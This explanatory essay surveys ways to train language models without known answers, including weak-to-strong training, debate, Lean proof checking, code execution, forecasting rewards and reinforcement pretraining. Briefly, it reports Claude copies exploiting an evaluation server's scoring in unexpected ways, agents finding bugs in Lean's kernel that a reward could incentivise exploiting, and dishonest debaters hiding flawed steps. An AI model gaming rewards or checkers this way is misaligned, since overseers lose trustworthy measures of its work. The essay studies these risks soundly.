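Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this setup in 2023, with GPT-2-sized teachers and students as large as GPT-4. On language tasks with the largest size gap between teacher and student, adding a loss term that reinforced the student's own confident answers raised the PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. For predicting which replies people would prefer, simple training on the teacher's labels recovered only about 10% of the performance gap.

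In 2026 Anthropic had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 search for better weak-to-strong methods. A third-party summary, *AI Agents Beat Humans on Weak-to-Strong Research*, reports that they reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.97 with a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student, compared with 0.23 for human researchers tuning existing methods. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the gain did not carry over to a commercial model. Another summary, *Claude AARs Beat Humans on Alignment, Fail in Production*, puts the improvement on Claude Sonnet at 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

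The copies of Claude could submit their methods to an evaluation server, which needed true labels to calculate a PGR. The students trained without those labels, but the search for a method depended on them. Anthropic also reported that the copies exploited the scoring in ways its researchers had not expected. A developer who ran such a search on questions nobody can answer would have no score to guide it.

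### Debate before a weaker judge

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two copies of a strong model argue for different answers, and a weaker judge picks the winner, which gets the reward. Debate is meant to help the judge recognise a flaw once an opponent has pointed it out, even if the judge could not have found it alone. A judge who cannot search the archives might not know Solheim's birthday, but could read the transcript line that one debater quotes and notice that the other has no source.

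In the best-known positive result for debate, Khan and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read, with a tool that marked which quotations were genuine. Model judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without a debate. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on more tasks the same year. Judges were consistently more accurate with debate than with a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong side. Debate also improved on the judge answering alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results were mixed when everyone had the same information.

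Those experiments mostly tested the judging, whereas Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to win debates about long stories. Judges became more accurate as a result. Training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent did not improve accuracy. This is some evidence that the opponent, and not just practice at arguing, makes the reward more accurate.

More recently, Engels and colleagues (2025) modelled oversight as a game between players with Elo ratings, as in chess. They estimated that an overseer facing a model rated 400 points higher would succeed in 52% of debates, but in fewer than 14% of cases in each of three other oversight games. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) addressed a problem with long arguments, in which a dishonest debater can split a false claim into a hundred plausible steps, one of them wrong. The honest debater may know the conclusion is false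 but be unable to find the wrong step. Their new rules let the honest debater win with about as much computation as the dishonest one, but only if small errors in the estimated probability of each step do not change the conclusion.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats debate and ICM as versions of one procedure, which looks for answers that fit together according to a pretrained model. In this theory, the procedure works when the pretrained model already approximates the process that produces the true data well, so the connection to the world has to come from pretraining.

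### What each method assumes about errors

If every model learned Solheim's birthday from a transcript with the wrong date, a CCS probe that finds the models' beliefs will report the wrong date. CCS assumes that no pattern of errors stands out in the activations more than truth does. ICM can tolerate mistakes that don't help the model predict other labels, but a family tree or an obituary based on the same transcript would make the wrong date more consistent with other labels. Peer prediction requires the models' errors to be independent once the truth is known, and here they are identical.

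Weak-to-strong training works best when the teacher's errors are scattered. If the teacher always accepts dates from this transcript, the student can learn to do the same. Debate can still work when many models share an error, because one good objection is enough, but it assumes that a debater can find the flaw and that the judge will recognise it. In this case, a debater would have to consult the parish register.

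## Programs, proof checkers and experiments as judges

Voting, peer prediction and debate test a model's answers against the outputs of other models or against other samples. Some claims can be tested more directly, by a computation or measurement that shows whether a proposed answer is right even though nobody knew the answer beforehand. This is useful whenever checking an answer is easier than finding it.

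### Testing an antiderivative at a few points

An antiderivative of a function f is a function F whose rate of change is f. Finding one can take ingenuity, but checking one takes only arithmetic, because over any interval from a to b the two functions must satisfy

F(b) − F(a) = ∫ₐᵇ f(x) dx

and a computer can estimate the right-hand side from values of f alone.

Suppose a question asks for an antiderivative of x cos x, and a model proposes x sin x + cos x. Between x = 1.95 and x = 2.05, the proposed function changes by −0.0833, from 1.4413 to 1.3580. This matches the integral of x cos x over the same interval, which is about −0.0832 (the width, 0.1, times the value at the midpoint, −0.832). The answer x sin x − cos x would have failed the check, because it changes by +0.0985.

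*LADDER* (Simonds and Yoshiyama, 2025) used this test as a training reward. Its program picks five random points between −10 and 10, makes the comparison over an interval of 0.1 around each, and accepts the answer if every pair agrees to within 1%. The test can accept wrong answers. Adding 0.001x to the right answer above makes it wrong, but the error exceeds 1% only where x cos x is close to zero, so five random points would miss it about 86% of the time. Early in the project, a larger flaw let models answer with the integral sign itself, which restates the question, and the researchers had to add a filter to reject such replies.

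The model also generated its own training data by writing easier variants of a few hard integrals, then easier variants of those. With 10 original problems and about 5,000 variants, Llama 3.2 3B went from 1% to 82% on 100 other integrals. The starting figure is low because the researchers had picked problems that this model could not solve and GPT-4o could. Training on the 10 problems alone never got it above 3%, as expected when nearly every group of samples contains only wrong answers. About 8% of the variants were practically unsolvable, but these only wasted computing time, because the model couldn't learn a wrong answer from a question with no answer key.

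A 7-billion-parameter model trained in the same way improved from 50% to 73% on the 20-question qualifying exam for MIT's 2025 Integration Bee. Further training on variants of each question it had failed raised the score to 90%. The 90% isn't comparable with a score from single attempts, because Simonds and Yoshiyama counted a question as solved if any answer during 100 training steps passed the numerical test.

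### Running code

A computer can also settle what a program does by running it. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model write programming exercises and solve them, and checked its answers by running Python code. In one kind of exercise, the model predicts a program's output for a given input. In another, it gets the program and the output and has to find an input. If the program squares a number and the output is 49, both 7 and −7 pass, because Python runs the program on the proposed input instead of comparing that input with a stored one. In the third kind, the model writes a program to fit a set of inputs and outputs. It sees only half of them, so it can't pass by listing the examples.

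The model also earns a reward for setting exercises of the right difficulty. If it solves an exercise in a fraction s of its attempts, the reward is 1 − s, or 0 if every attempt or no attempt succeeds. An exercise that it solves once in eight attempts therefore earns 0.875.

This training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder on existing programming and mathematics tests from 40.2% to 50.4%. The best comparable model trained on collected problems scored 48.6%. Most of the gain was in mathematics (23.9% to 39.1%), although every training exercise was about code. Llama 3.1 8B gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from ordinary labelled mathematics problems. As in the experiments with eight training questions, the size of the gain seems to depend on what the model had learned in pretraining.

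Running a Python program is an almost perfectly reliable way to find out what it returns. Developers usually want to know whether the program does what the user asked, and for that they rely on tests. Suppose a model writes a program that finds the weekday of any date by counting days from today, but treats every fourth year as a leap year, including 1900, which was not one. The program is right for every date from March 1900 to February 2100, so it passes any test suite made up of recent dates. But it returns Monday for 14 March 1871, which was a Tuesday. A reward based on those tests would reinforce the mistake. More tests help only if they cover the cases where the program fails. If a bug affects 1% of inputs, 20 random tests miss it 82% of the time.

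### Proof assistants

Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes this checking as exhaustive, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

The simplest way to train on a proof checker's verdicts is to have a model write several complete proofs of one statement, compile each in Lean, and use the results as rewards in a group-relative update, as in *Leanabell-Prover* (2025). *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which works step by step. A 3-billion-parameter network suggests next steps and estimates how many more the proof will need. A search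 program tries the most promising suggestions in Lean, which either rejects a step or returns what remains to be proved. Training deducts one point for each step, which favours short proofs.

AlphaProof needed no answers, but it needed statements in Lean, and people had written too few. A language model translated about 1 million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, many of them different versions of the same problem. Some translations changed a problem's meaning but were still usable, because AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement, and Lean could check either result. If AlphaProof ran out of time, the statement stayed undecided.

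Finding a proof takes a lot of computing even when checking it takes little. AlphaProof's main training run took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip), equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest of the competition, but it needed days of computing, far longer than contestants get. On other competition problems, increasing the search time from 2 minutes to 12 hours on one chip raised the share solved by more than 10 percentage points. Training on variants of each remaining problem, which took up to hundreds of chip-days per problem, added another 15 percentage points.

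### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. It is about 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that it came without a readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

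The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had reported that statement before any proof existed. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly this statement. Dozens of people compiled the files, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the result. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* describes a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

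An answer key for this question could have contained only the word "true", which a model could have guessed. Lean checked the argument itself, which nobody had before. But Lean's verdict doesn't explain why the argument works. Two days after the release, Rubinstein's readable account was still a 265-page draft that reduced the hypothesis to thirteen others without fully proving any of them. A reward can be based on the verdict alone, so a model could learn from a proof like this before any person understood it.

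### When the formal statement is wrong

Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what its writer meant. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard's post on the Xena blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), illustrates this with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem: aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. Lean accepts this as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

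That slip is fairly harmless, because any attempt to prove the statement will fail. A slip that makes a statement easier to prove is worse. If the statement required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, and a short proof would pass without showing anything about Fermat's equation. Such slips are tolerable in AlphaProof's practice problems, because it is learning to prove or disprove each statement as written. They do harm when someone takes the verdict as an answer to the original question.

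Experts can usually spot a misstatement in two lines of code, but some statements depend on thousands of lines. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a very long theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and in November Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. The code can also cover less than the paper it accompanies. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, with Lean code for 290 theorems. Buzzard found about 38 of these whose code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did. Checking still has clear value. Three papers in the release, all without Lean code, have since been retracted over a sign error.

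### When the judge is another model

Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language, which Lean can't read. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to judge such proofs. Experts first scored a sample of proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). The judge wrote a list of problems and a score s′, and its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the expert's score.

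Under this reward, a judge that gives a bad proof a 0 earns the full reward even if the error it describes does not exist. The researchers therefore trained a second judge, also on experts' scores, to assess whether the reported errors were real, and multiplied the two rewards. The average quality of the first judge's reports, as scored by the second judge, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

The model that writes the proofs must also assess them. The proof's score makes up 76% of the model's reward, and the accuracy of its self-assessment makes up 24%. A fatally flawed proof earns 0.24 if the model correctly explains what is wrong with it, and nothing if the model calls it perfect. In the last two rounds of training, the judges also replaced the experts in labelling new proofs. They examined each proof many times and gave it the lowest score that enough confirmed reports supported, or 1 if no report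 of an error was confirmed.

The finished model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. It also solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Human experts graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the trained judge.

For the hardest problems, the model kept revising until one of its proofs passed 64 checks in a row. If each check had an independent 10% chance of detecting a flaw, all 64 would miss it only 0.1% of the time. More checks therefore help catch flaws that a single check misses by chance, but the same model wrote and checked the proofs, so a mistake it cannot detect could pass every time.

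He et al. argue that rewards from external programs scale better than majority votes, because a compiler does not become a weaker judge as the model improves. They list DeepSeekMath-V2 as an example, alongside AlphaProof and Absolute Zero, but their argument doesn't apply to it. Its judge was trained on experts' scores and then on labels from earlier judges, so it may be unable to assess harder proofs. Shao et al. checked the automatic labels and found that they agreed well with experts, which is encouraging for competition problems but weaker evidence about research mathematics.

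Even a fixed program becomes more vulnerable as models improve, because stronger models are better at finding its bugs. In 2026, AI agents proved very effective at finding flaws in Lean's kernel, according to Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Lean now includes four additional kernels, since two independently written programs are unlikely to share a bug. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it is consistent, assuming that the set theory behind it is. Claude wrote that proof under the close supervision of Breitner, who has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a kernel bug unprompted (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). A reward that depends on a single kernel would still give an agent a reason to exploit that kernel's bugs.

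### Simulators and laboratory experiments

Simulators extend this kind of checking to questions about how something behaves. A chess or Go simulator is an exact judge because it applies the rules of the game. Hubert and colleagues note that systems related to AlphaProof have learned these games by playing, and that others have optimised quantum dynamics. A simulator of a physical system, however, is a theory about the world, and its mistakes are shared errors. For example, a simulator that leaves out friction will reward every design that works only without friction.

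Searching through many designs for the highest simulator score makes the simulator's errors matter more. Suppose 1,000 designs are equally good, but their simulator scores contain random, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest-scoring design will appear 3.2 points better than it is. Noisy measurements cause the same problem, so the winning design needs a new test.

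A laboratory experiment tests a claim directly against the world, but it is slow. The training run on eight mathematics questions by Rahman and colleagues used about 254,000 verdicts. A single processor could produce that many in six days if each took two seconds, the time limit for one numerical check in LADDER. A laboratory that makes 1,000 measurements a day would need more than eight months to make that many, and each measurement would use up materials.

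Measurement noise adds to the time needed. Suppose two compounds differ in strength by exactly one standard deviation of the measurement error. One measurement of each ranks them correctly 76% of the time. To reach 98%, the laboratory needs eight measurements of each, which would stretch the eight months to more than five years. Training might not need the repeats. Wilson and colleagues' experiments with flipped verdicts suggest that random errors mostly shrink the average update without changing its direction, so testing more compounds once each may be better. But a badly calibrated instrument shifts many results in the same direction, and repeating the measurement on it doesn't help.

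LADDER, Absolute Zero and AlphaProof avoid these costs because their rewards come entirely from computation. Their results show what is possible when checking is fast and cheap, and may not carry over to chemistry or medicine. He et al. describe extending cheap checking to new scientific fields as an open challenge.

### Facts that no program can check

Most everyday questions are about who did what and when, and these have no formal version that a program could test. Lean can prove that Ingrid Solheim was born on a Tuesday if somebody first enters 14 March 1871 as an assumption, but it can also prove that she was born on a Saturday if the date entered is 4 March. A program can detect some conflicts between such claims, such as a death before a birth or an age that doesn't fit the dates, but it can't determine which date is right. No experiment can repeat the birth, so somebody still has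 to check the date in the parish register.

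## Later events and unread text as labels

Many facts will become public without a developer paying anyone to look them up. For example, a model can forecast the result of an election or trial, and the developer can reward it for accuracy once the result is known. The next words of a document can similarly serve as the answer to a question about how it continues.

### From a question to a reward

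To train a model on events, developers write a question with a clear deadline, such as whether a county archive will publish scans of its parish registers by 30 June. They choose a forecast date before the deadline and give the model only documents from before that date. The model reasons and states a probability p. After the deadline, a program or another model looks up the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A formula turns p and y into a reward for the usual policy-gradient update. Most developers avoid the wait by choosing questions whose outcomes are already known but too recent to be in the model's training data.

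A common formula is the Brier score, (p − y)², for which lower is better, so the reward is its negative. If the event's true chance is q, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecast doesn't affect the last term, and the term before it is zero only when p = q. The model therefore does best on average by stating the true chance, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. The table compares the scores with the average absolute error |p − y| for an event with a true chance of 70%.

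| Stated probability | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Average Brier score | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Absolute error is not a proper scoring rule, because it would train the model to claim certainty about anything more likely than not. The log score, the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is proper and penalizes false certainty more heavily than the Brier score does.

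### How group-relative training can spoil a proper score

Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation can undo this incentive. Suppose that half of a large group of samples say 70% and half say 90%, and the true chance is 70%. Without the division, a 90% forecast has an advantage of +0.04 if the event happens and −0.16 if it doesn't, or −0.02 on average, so training discourages it. With the division, the two advantages become +1 and −1, or +0.4 on average, so training favours the overconfident forecast.

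Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, worked out what the divided update aims at for questions with any number of outcomes. In place of the true chance q(k) of outcome k, the target is proportional to

q(k) / σ(k)

where σ(k) is the spread of the samples' scores if k happens (leaving out a tiny constant). In the example, the spreads are 0.04 and 0.16, so the target for the event is 17.5 / (17.5 + 1.875), or about 90%. In their experiments, the division made probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the model's favoured outcome was right.

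Turtel, Franklin and colleagues had already reported such overconfidence in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025). With the division, 39% of their model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 8% without it. One forecast gave a probability of exactly zero that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event.

### What training on outcomes has achieved

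Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, and about 90,000 generated by a program (the paper also gives this second number as 100,000). Each prompt for a Polymarket question included earlier news headlines. They trained the model on the questions in date order and used each one only once, because repeated passes taught the model the outcomes.

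A follow-up, *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), used the log score to train Qwen3-32B on 5,120 generated questions. It tested the model on 500 more generated questions and on 293 that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. The table gives Brier scores for both studies. The larger model is OpenAI's o1 in the first row and Qwen3-235B in the others.

| Test questions | Before training | After training | Larger model | Market price |
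|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket (2025 study) | 0.215 | 0.190 | 0.202 | 0.151 |
| Metaculus (2026 study) | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.211 | – |
| Generated (2026 study) | 0.243 | 0.198 | 0.226 | – |

The 0.190 comes from combining seven forecasts per question, and it closes about two fifths of the gap between the untrained model and the market.

On Metaculus, Qwen3-32B's Brier score improved by 0.068, or 27%, and the average gap between its stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 0.22 to 0.10. Its original score was poor, at about 0.25, which is the score from always answering 50%. A calibration gap of 0.22 adds at least 0.047 (its square) to a Brier score, so much of the improvement may have come from less overconfidence rather than better judgments about which events were likely.

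Everyone who wrote the 2026 paper works for Lightning Rod Labs, as do three of the five people who wrote the 2025 paper. The company's system generated the artificial questions in the 2025 study, and the 2026 paper promotes the company's data platform. The Metaculus result is more persuasive than the 19% improvement on generated questions because people outside the company wrote the Metaculus questions.

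Both studies used events that had already happened, whereas *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on events that had not happened yet. Every evening for eight days, a program set 500 questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April would be 84–85°F. The models searched the web and gave probabilities. The next evening, a program collected the outcomes and updated the models. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration on the same 500 new questions generally improved from one day's version to the next. The search tool could also reach betting sites, so the models may have partly learned to look up the odds.

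One outcome can also be used to score forecasts made on several dates. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, to search dated news and forecast 1,028 events, at an average of about four dates each. Its Brier score on new events fell from 0.731 to 0.626, and the outcome it rated most likely was correct 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%. This version of the score adds up the squared errors for all possible outcomes and can reach 2, so it is not comparable with the scores above. Training on one date per event lowered the score only to 0.668. The extra dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks before the outcome.

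The researchers gave the trained and untrained models the same articles to find the source of the gain. The trained model still scored about 0.06 better. Four different models scored only 0.011 to 0.016 better with articles found by the trained model than with articles found by the untrained one. Most of the gain therefore came from better turning evidence into probabilities. The trained model still did worse than the betting crowd, giving the actual outcome, on geometric average, about two thirds of the probability that the crowd did.

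### Leaks from after the cut-off date

Live questions can't leak their outcomes, but they limit training to events that resolve soon. FutureWorld discarded an average of 36% of its questions because their outcomes were unavailable at the scheduled time. Questions about past events avoid the delay, but the answer may already be in the question, the documents or the model's memory.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives many examples of how forecasting tests can reveal answers. A search for "wuhan", with results restricted to before December 2018, featured the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only during the pandemic. The choice of questions can also reveal answers. Suppose a question written in 2021 asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. A model that knows it is answering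 in 2025, and that the outcome is already known, can deduce that she did not. For reasons like this, at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another needed no real forecasting.

Generated questions often contain their own answers. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, had one model write questions from 248,000 news articles and another select the best. Over 40% of the selected questions contained the answer, despite instructions to avoid this. Training on unfiltered questions made a model worse at forecasting, possibly because it learned to look for such clues. The researchers had the second model rewrite the faulty questions and discarded any that still contained the answer.

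Even a partial leak can distort scores. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, suppose that leaked information moves an honest forecast a fraction w of the way towards the outcome. The remaining error is 1 − w times the original, so the Brier score falls by the fraction

1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w)

Moving a forecast halfway to the leaked answer (w = 0.5) therefore gives 75% of the benefit of knowing the answer. For example, if a forecast would be 70% without the leak but becomes 85% with it, and the event happens, the score falls from 0.09 to 0.0225.

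Leaks are also hard to detect. A common test compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cut-off, and better scores on the earlier events usually count as evidence of a leak. Zhang and Stadie compared five leading models' scores on earlier and later events, using only events at least 30 days after each model's cut-off. Four of the models did significantly better on the earlier events, although they could not have memorised any of the outcomes. What models know about the period just before their cut-off helps them more in forecasting events soon after it than later ones.

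### Wrong, noisy and unreported outcomes

Outcome labels usually come from someone's report of the event. Turtel and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the resolver, which determined outcomes from later news, and discarded cases it could not settle with high confidence. A proper scoring rule rewards a model for predicting the recorded outcome, so recording errors change which forecast scores best. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, but the resolver records one in seven of the events that happen as not having happened, because none of its sources covered them. The forecast that scores best is then 60%, and training on more questions of the same kind won't correct the error. If the resolver instead reverses 10% of all outcomes at random, the forecast that scores best is 66%.

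A correctly recorded outcome is still weak evidence of how good a single forecast was. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) points out that about 30% of events given well-calibrated forecasts of 70% will not happen. A forecast of 80% for such an event gets a better Brier score than the honest 70% whenever the event happens, which is about 70% of the time. The honest forecast is better by only 0.01 on average, and it takes about 340 independent questions for that advantage to reach twice its standard error.

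Many questions are not independent, because one election can decide dozens of them. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster could top a benchmark by betting everything on one candidate, but would also have a high chance of failing badly. Training on many questions that depend on one result could reward the same gamble.

News also covers things that happened more than things that didn't. If a company closes in early 2025, its third-quarter revenue will be zero, but a program that writes questions from later news is unlikely to ask about it. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could answer over 80% of the yes-or-no questions in one news-based dataset, which suggests that the questions contained shortcuts. The training set of Chandak and colleagues came from five news outlets, and about two thirds of its answers were names of people or places. They warn that newspapers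 report some events late, so an article published before the supposed date of the outcome may already contain the answer.

### Does forecasting help with facts about the past?

An event next month can help a model learn Ingrid Solheim's birthday only if it reveals old evidence. If the archive were to publish scans of its register, a developer could ask the model for her birthday beforehand and score the answer once the scans appeared. For most past facts, practice at forecasting could at most improve how well the model weighs evidence and judges its own uncertainty.

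Chandak and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B on 52,183 filtered short-answer questions and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The short-answer questions cost about $2,200 to produce, or 4 cents each, compared with prizes of $500 or $5,000 for each winning question in Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers then tested the model without documents on SimpleQA, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which have settled answers, and its calibration improved on all three. A system could use the better-calibrated probabilities to abstain, for example by answering "I do not know" when the stated probability is below 10%.

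The result doesn't show that the model learned more facts. The improvement may have come from the reward's score for stated confidence rather than from forecasting, since Damani and colleagues had already improved calibration on new datasets by using such a score with known answers.

The choice of reward changed how often the model guessed. With the confidence score alone, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions. Under that score, an answer with a 10% chance of being right and an honestly stated confidence scores only 0.01 on average, barely more than the 0 for "Unknown". Adding a point for a correct answer raised that average to 0.11, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so the model still gets the highest average reward by stating its confidence honestly. But it then makes many more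 guesses that are unlikely to be right, and these are useful only to readers who see the probabilities.

### Reinforcement learning on unlabelled text

Ordinary pretraining already uses the next token as a label. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, turn it into a reinforcement learning problem. The model reads the start of a document, reasons about how it continues, and commits to a prediction. The reward is

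r = 1 if the prediction exactly matches the start of the true continuation and ends at a token boundary, and 0 otherwise

The model makes eight attempts at each position, and a group-relative update reinforces the reasoning behind the successful ones.

Dong and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model that could already reason, using positions that were hard for a smaller model to predict. On the easiest of three sets of test positions, the trained model's accuracy was 45.1%, compared with 41.6% for the original model predicting directly. On the hardest set, accuracy rose from 20.4% to 23.8%. The original model got only 3.3% of the easiest set right when it reasoned before predicting, so part of the training went into learning an unfamiliar task. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, an exam-style test in many subjects, rose from 68.9% to 71.1%. Dong and colleagues propose the method for web text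 in general, but they trained the model on 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions.

Unlike ordinary pretraining, an exact-match reward gives no signal when every attempt is wrong. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, avoid the need for a lucky guess by rewarding reasoning for making the true next token more probable:

r(c) = log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, c) − log p̄(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

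Here c is the reasoning, xₜ is the next token in the document, and p̄ is the prediction that a slowly updated copy of the model makes without reasoning. The reward, averaged over possible next tokens, equals the amount by which the reasoning reduces cross-entropy.

Suppose a page gives Marie Curie's birth date and the date of her first Nobel Prize, and the next token is her age, "36". If the copy gives "36" a probability of 5% and subtracting the dates raises it to 60%, the reward is log(0.60 / 0.05), or about 2.5. A reasoning mistake that lowers the probability to 1% gets a reward of −1.6. If the model can't already recall Solheim's birthday or find clues to it on the page, reasoning won't help and the reward stays near zero. The update changes only the probabilities of the reasoning tokens, so unlike ordinary pretraining, it doesn't directly teach the model the date.

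The method raised the average score of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics and science tests from 30.3% to 36.0%, while ordinary pretraining on the same text raised it to 30.9%. The method also worked with web-crawl data alone. A 12-billion-parameter model improved from 42.8% to 61.3%, but its lead over the version without this training shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8 after both received the same fine-tuning and RLVR. Much of the 18.5-point gain was therefore in skills the model would have learned in later training anyway.

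Hatamizadeh and colleagues also compared the two methods on the 1.7-billion-parameter model. With the same amount of text, their method scored 43.4% and Reinforcement Pre-Training scored 41.7%. With equal computation, the scores were 42.9% and 35.7%.

### More text, but still only text

In the classification by He and colleagues, both methods use rewards that come from outside the model and grow with the supply of data. At every position in a corpus, the model can predict what comes next and be checked against the actual text. The text can contradict an answer that most of the model's samples share, whereas a majority vote among those samples would accept it. Computation limits how much text can be used this way. In their standard setting, Hatamizadeh and colleagues sample 16 passages of reasoning, each up to 2,048 tokens long, to score one token of text. They used only one token per document,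 and the computation for 170 million tokens of text would have covered 6 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining.

The reward measures agreement with what somebody wrote, however large the corpus. If a page wrongly gives Solheim's birthday as 4 March, reasoning that recalls the true date from the register lowers the reward. Reasoning can rarely help predict a random typing error, but it can help predict a common misconception, for instance by inferring from a page's style that its author believes it. The reward could therefore make a model better at reproducing shared errors, the kind that models learned most readily in Krestnikov's experiments. The main tests in both papers are academic questions with accepted answers, which don't measure whether this happens.
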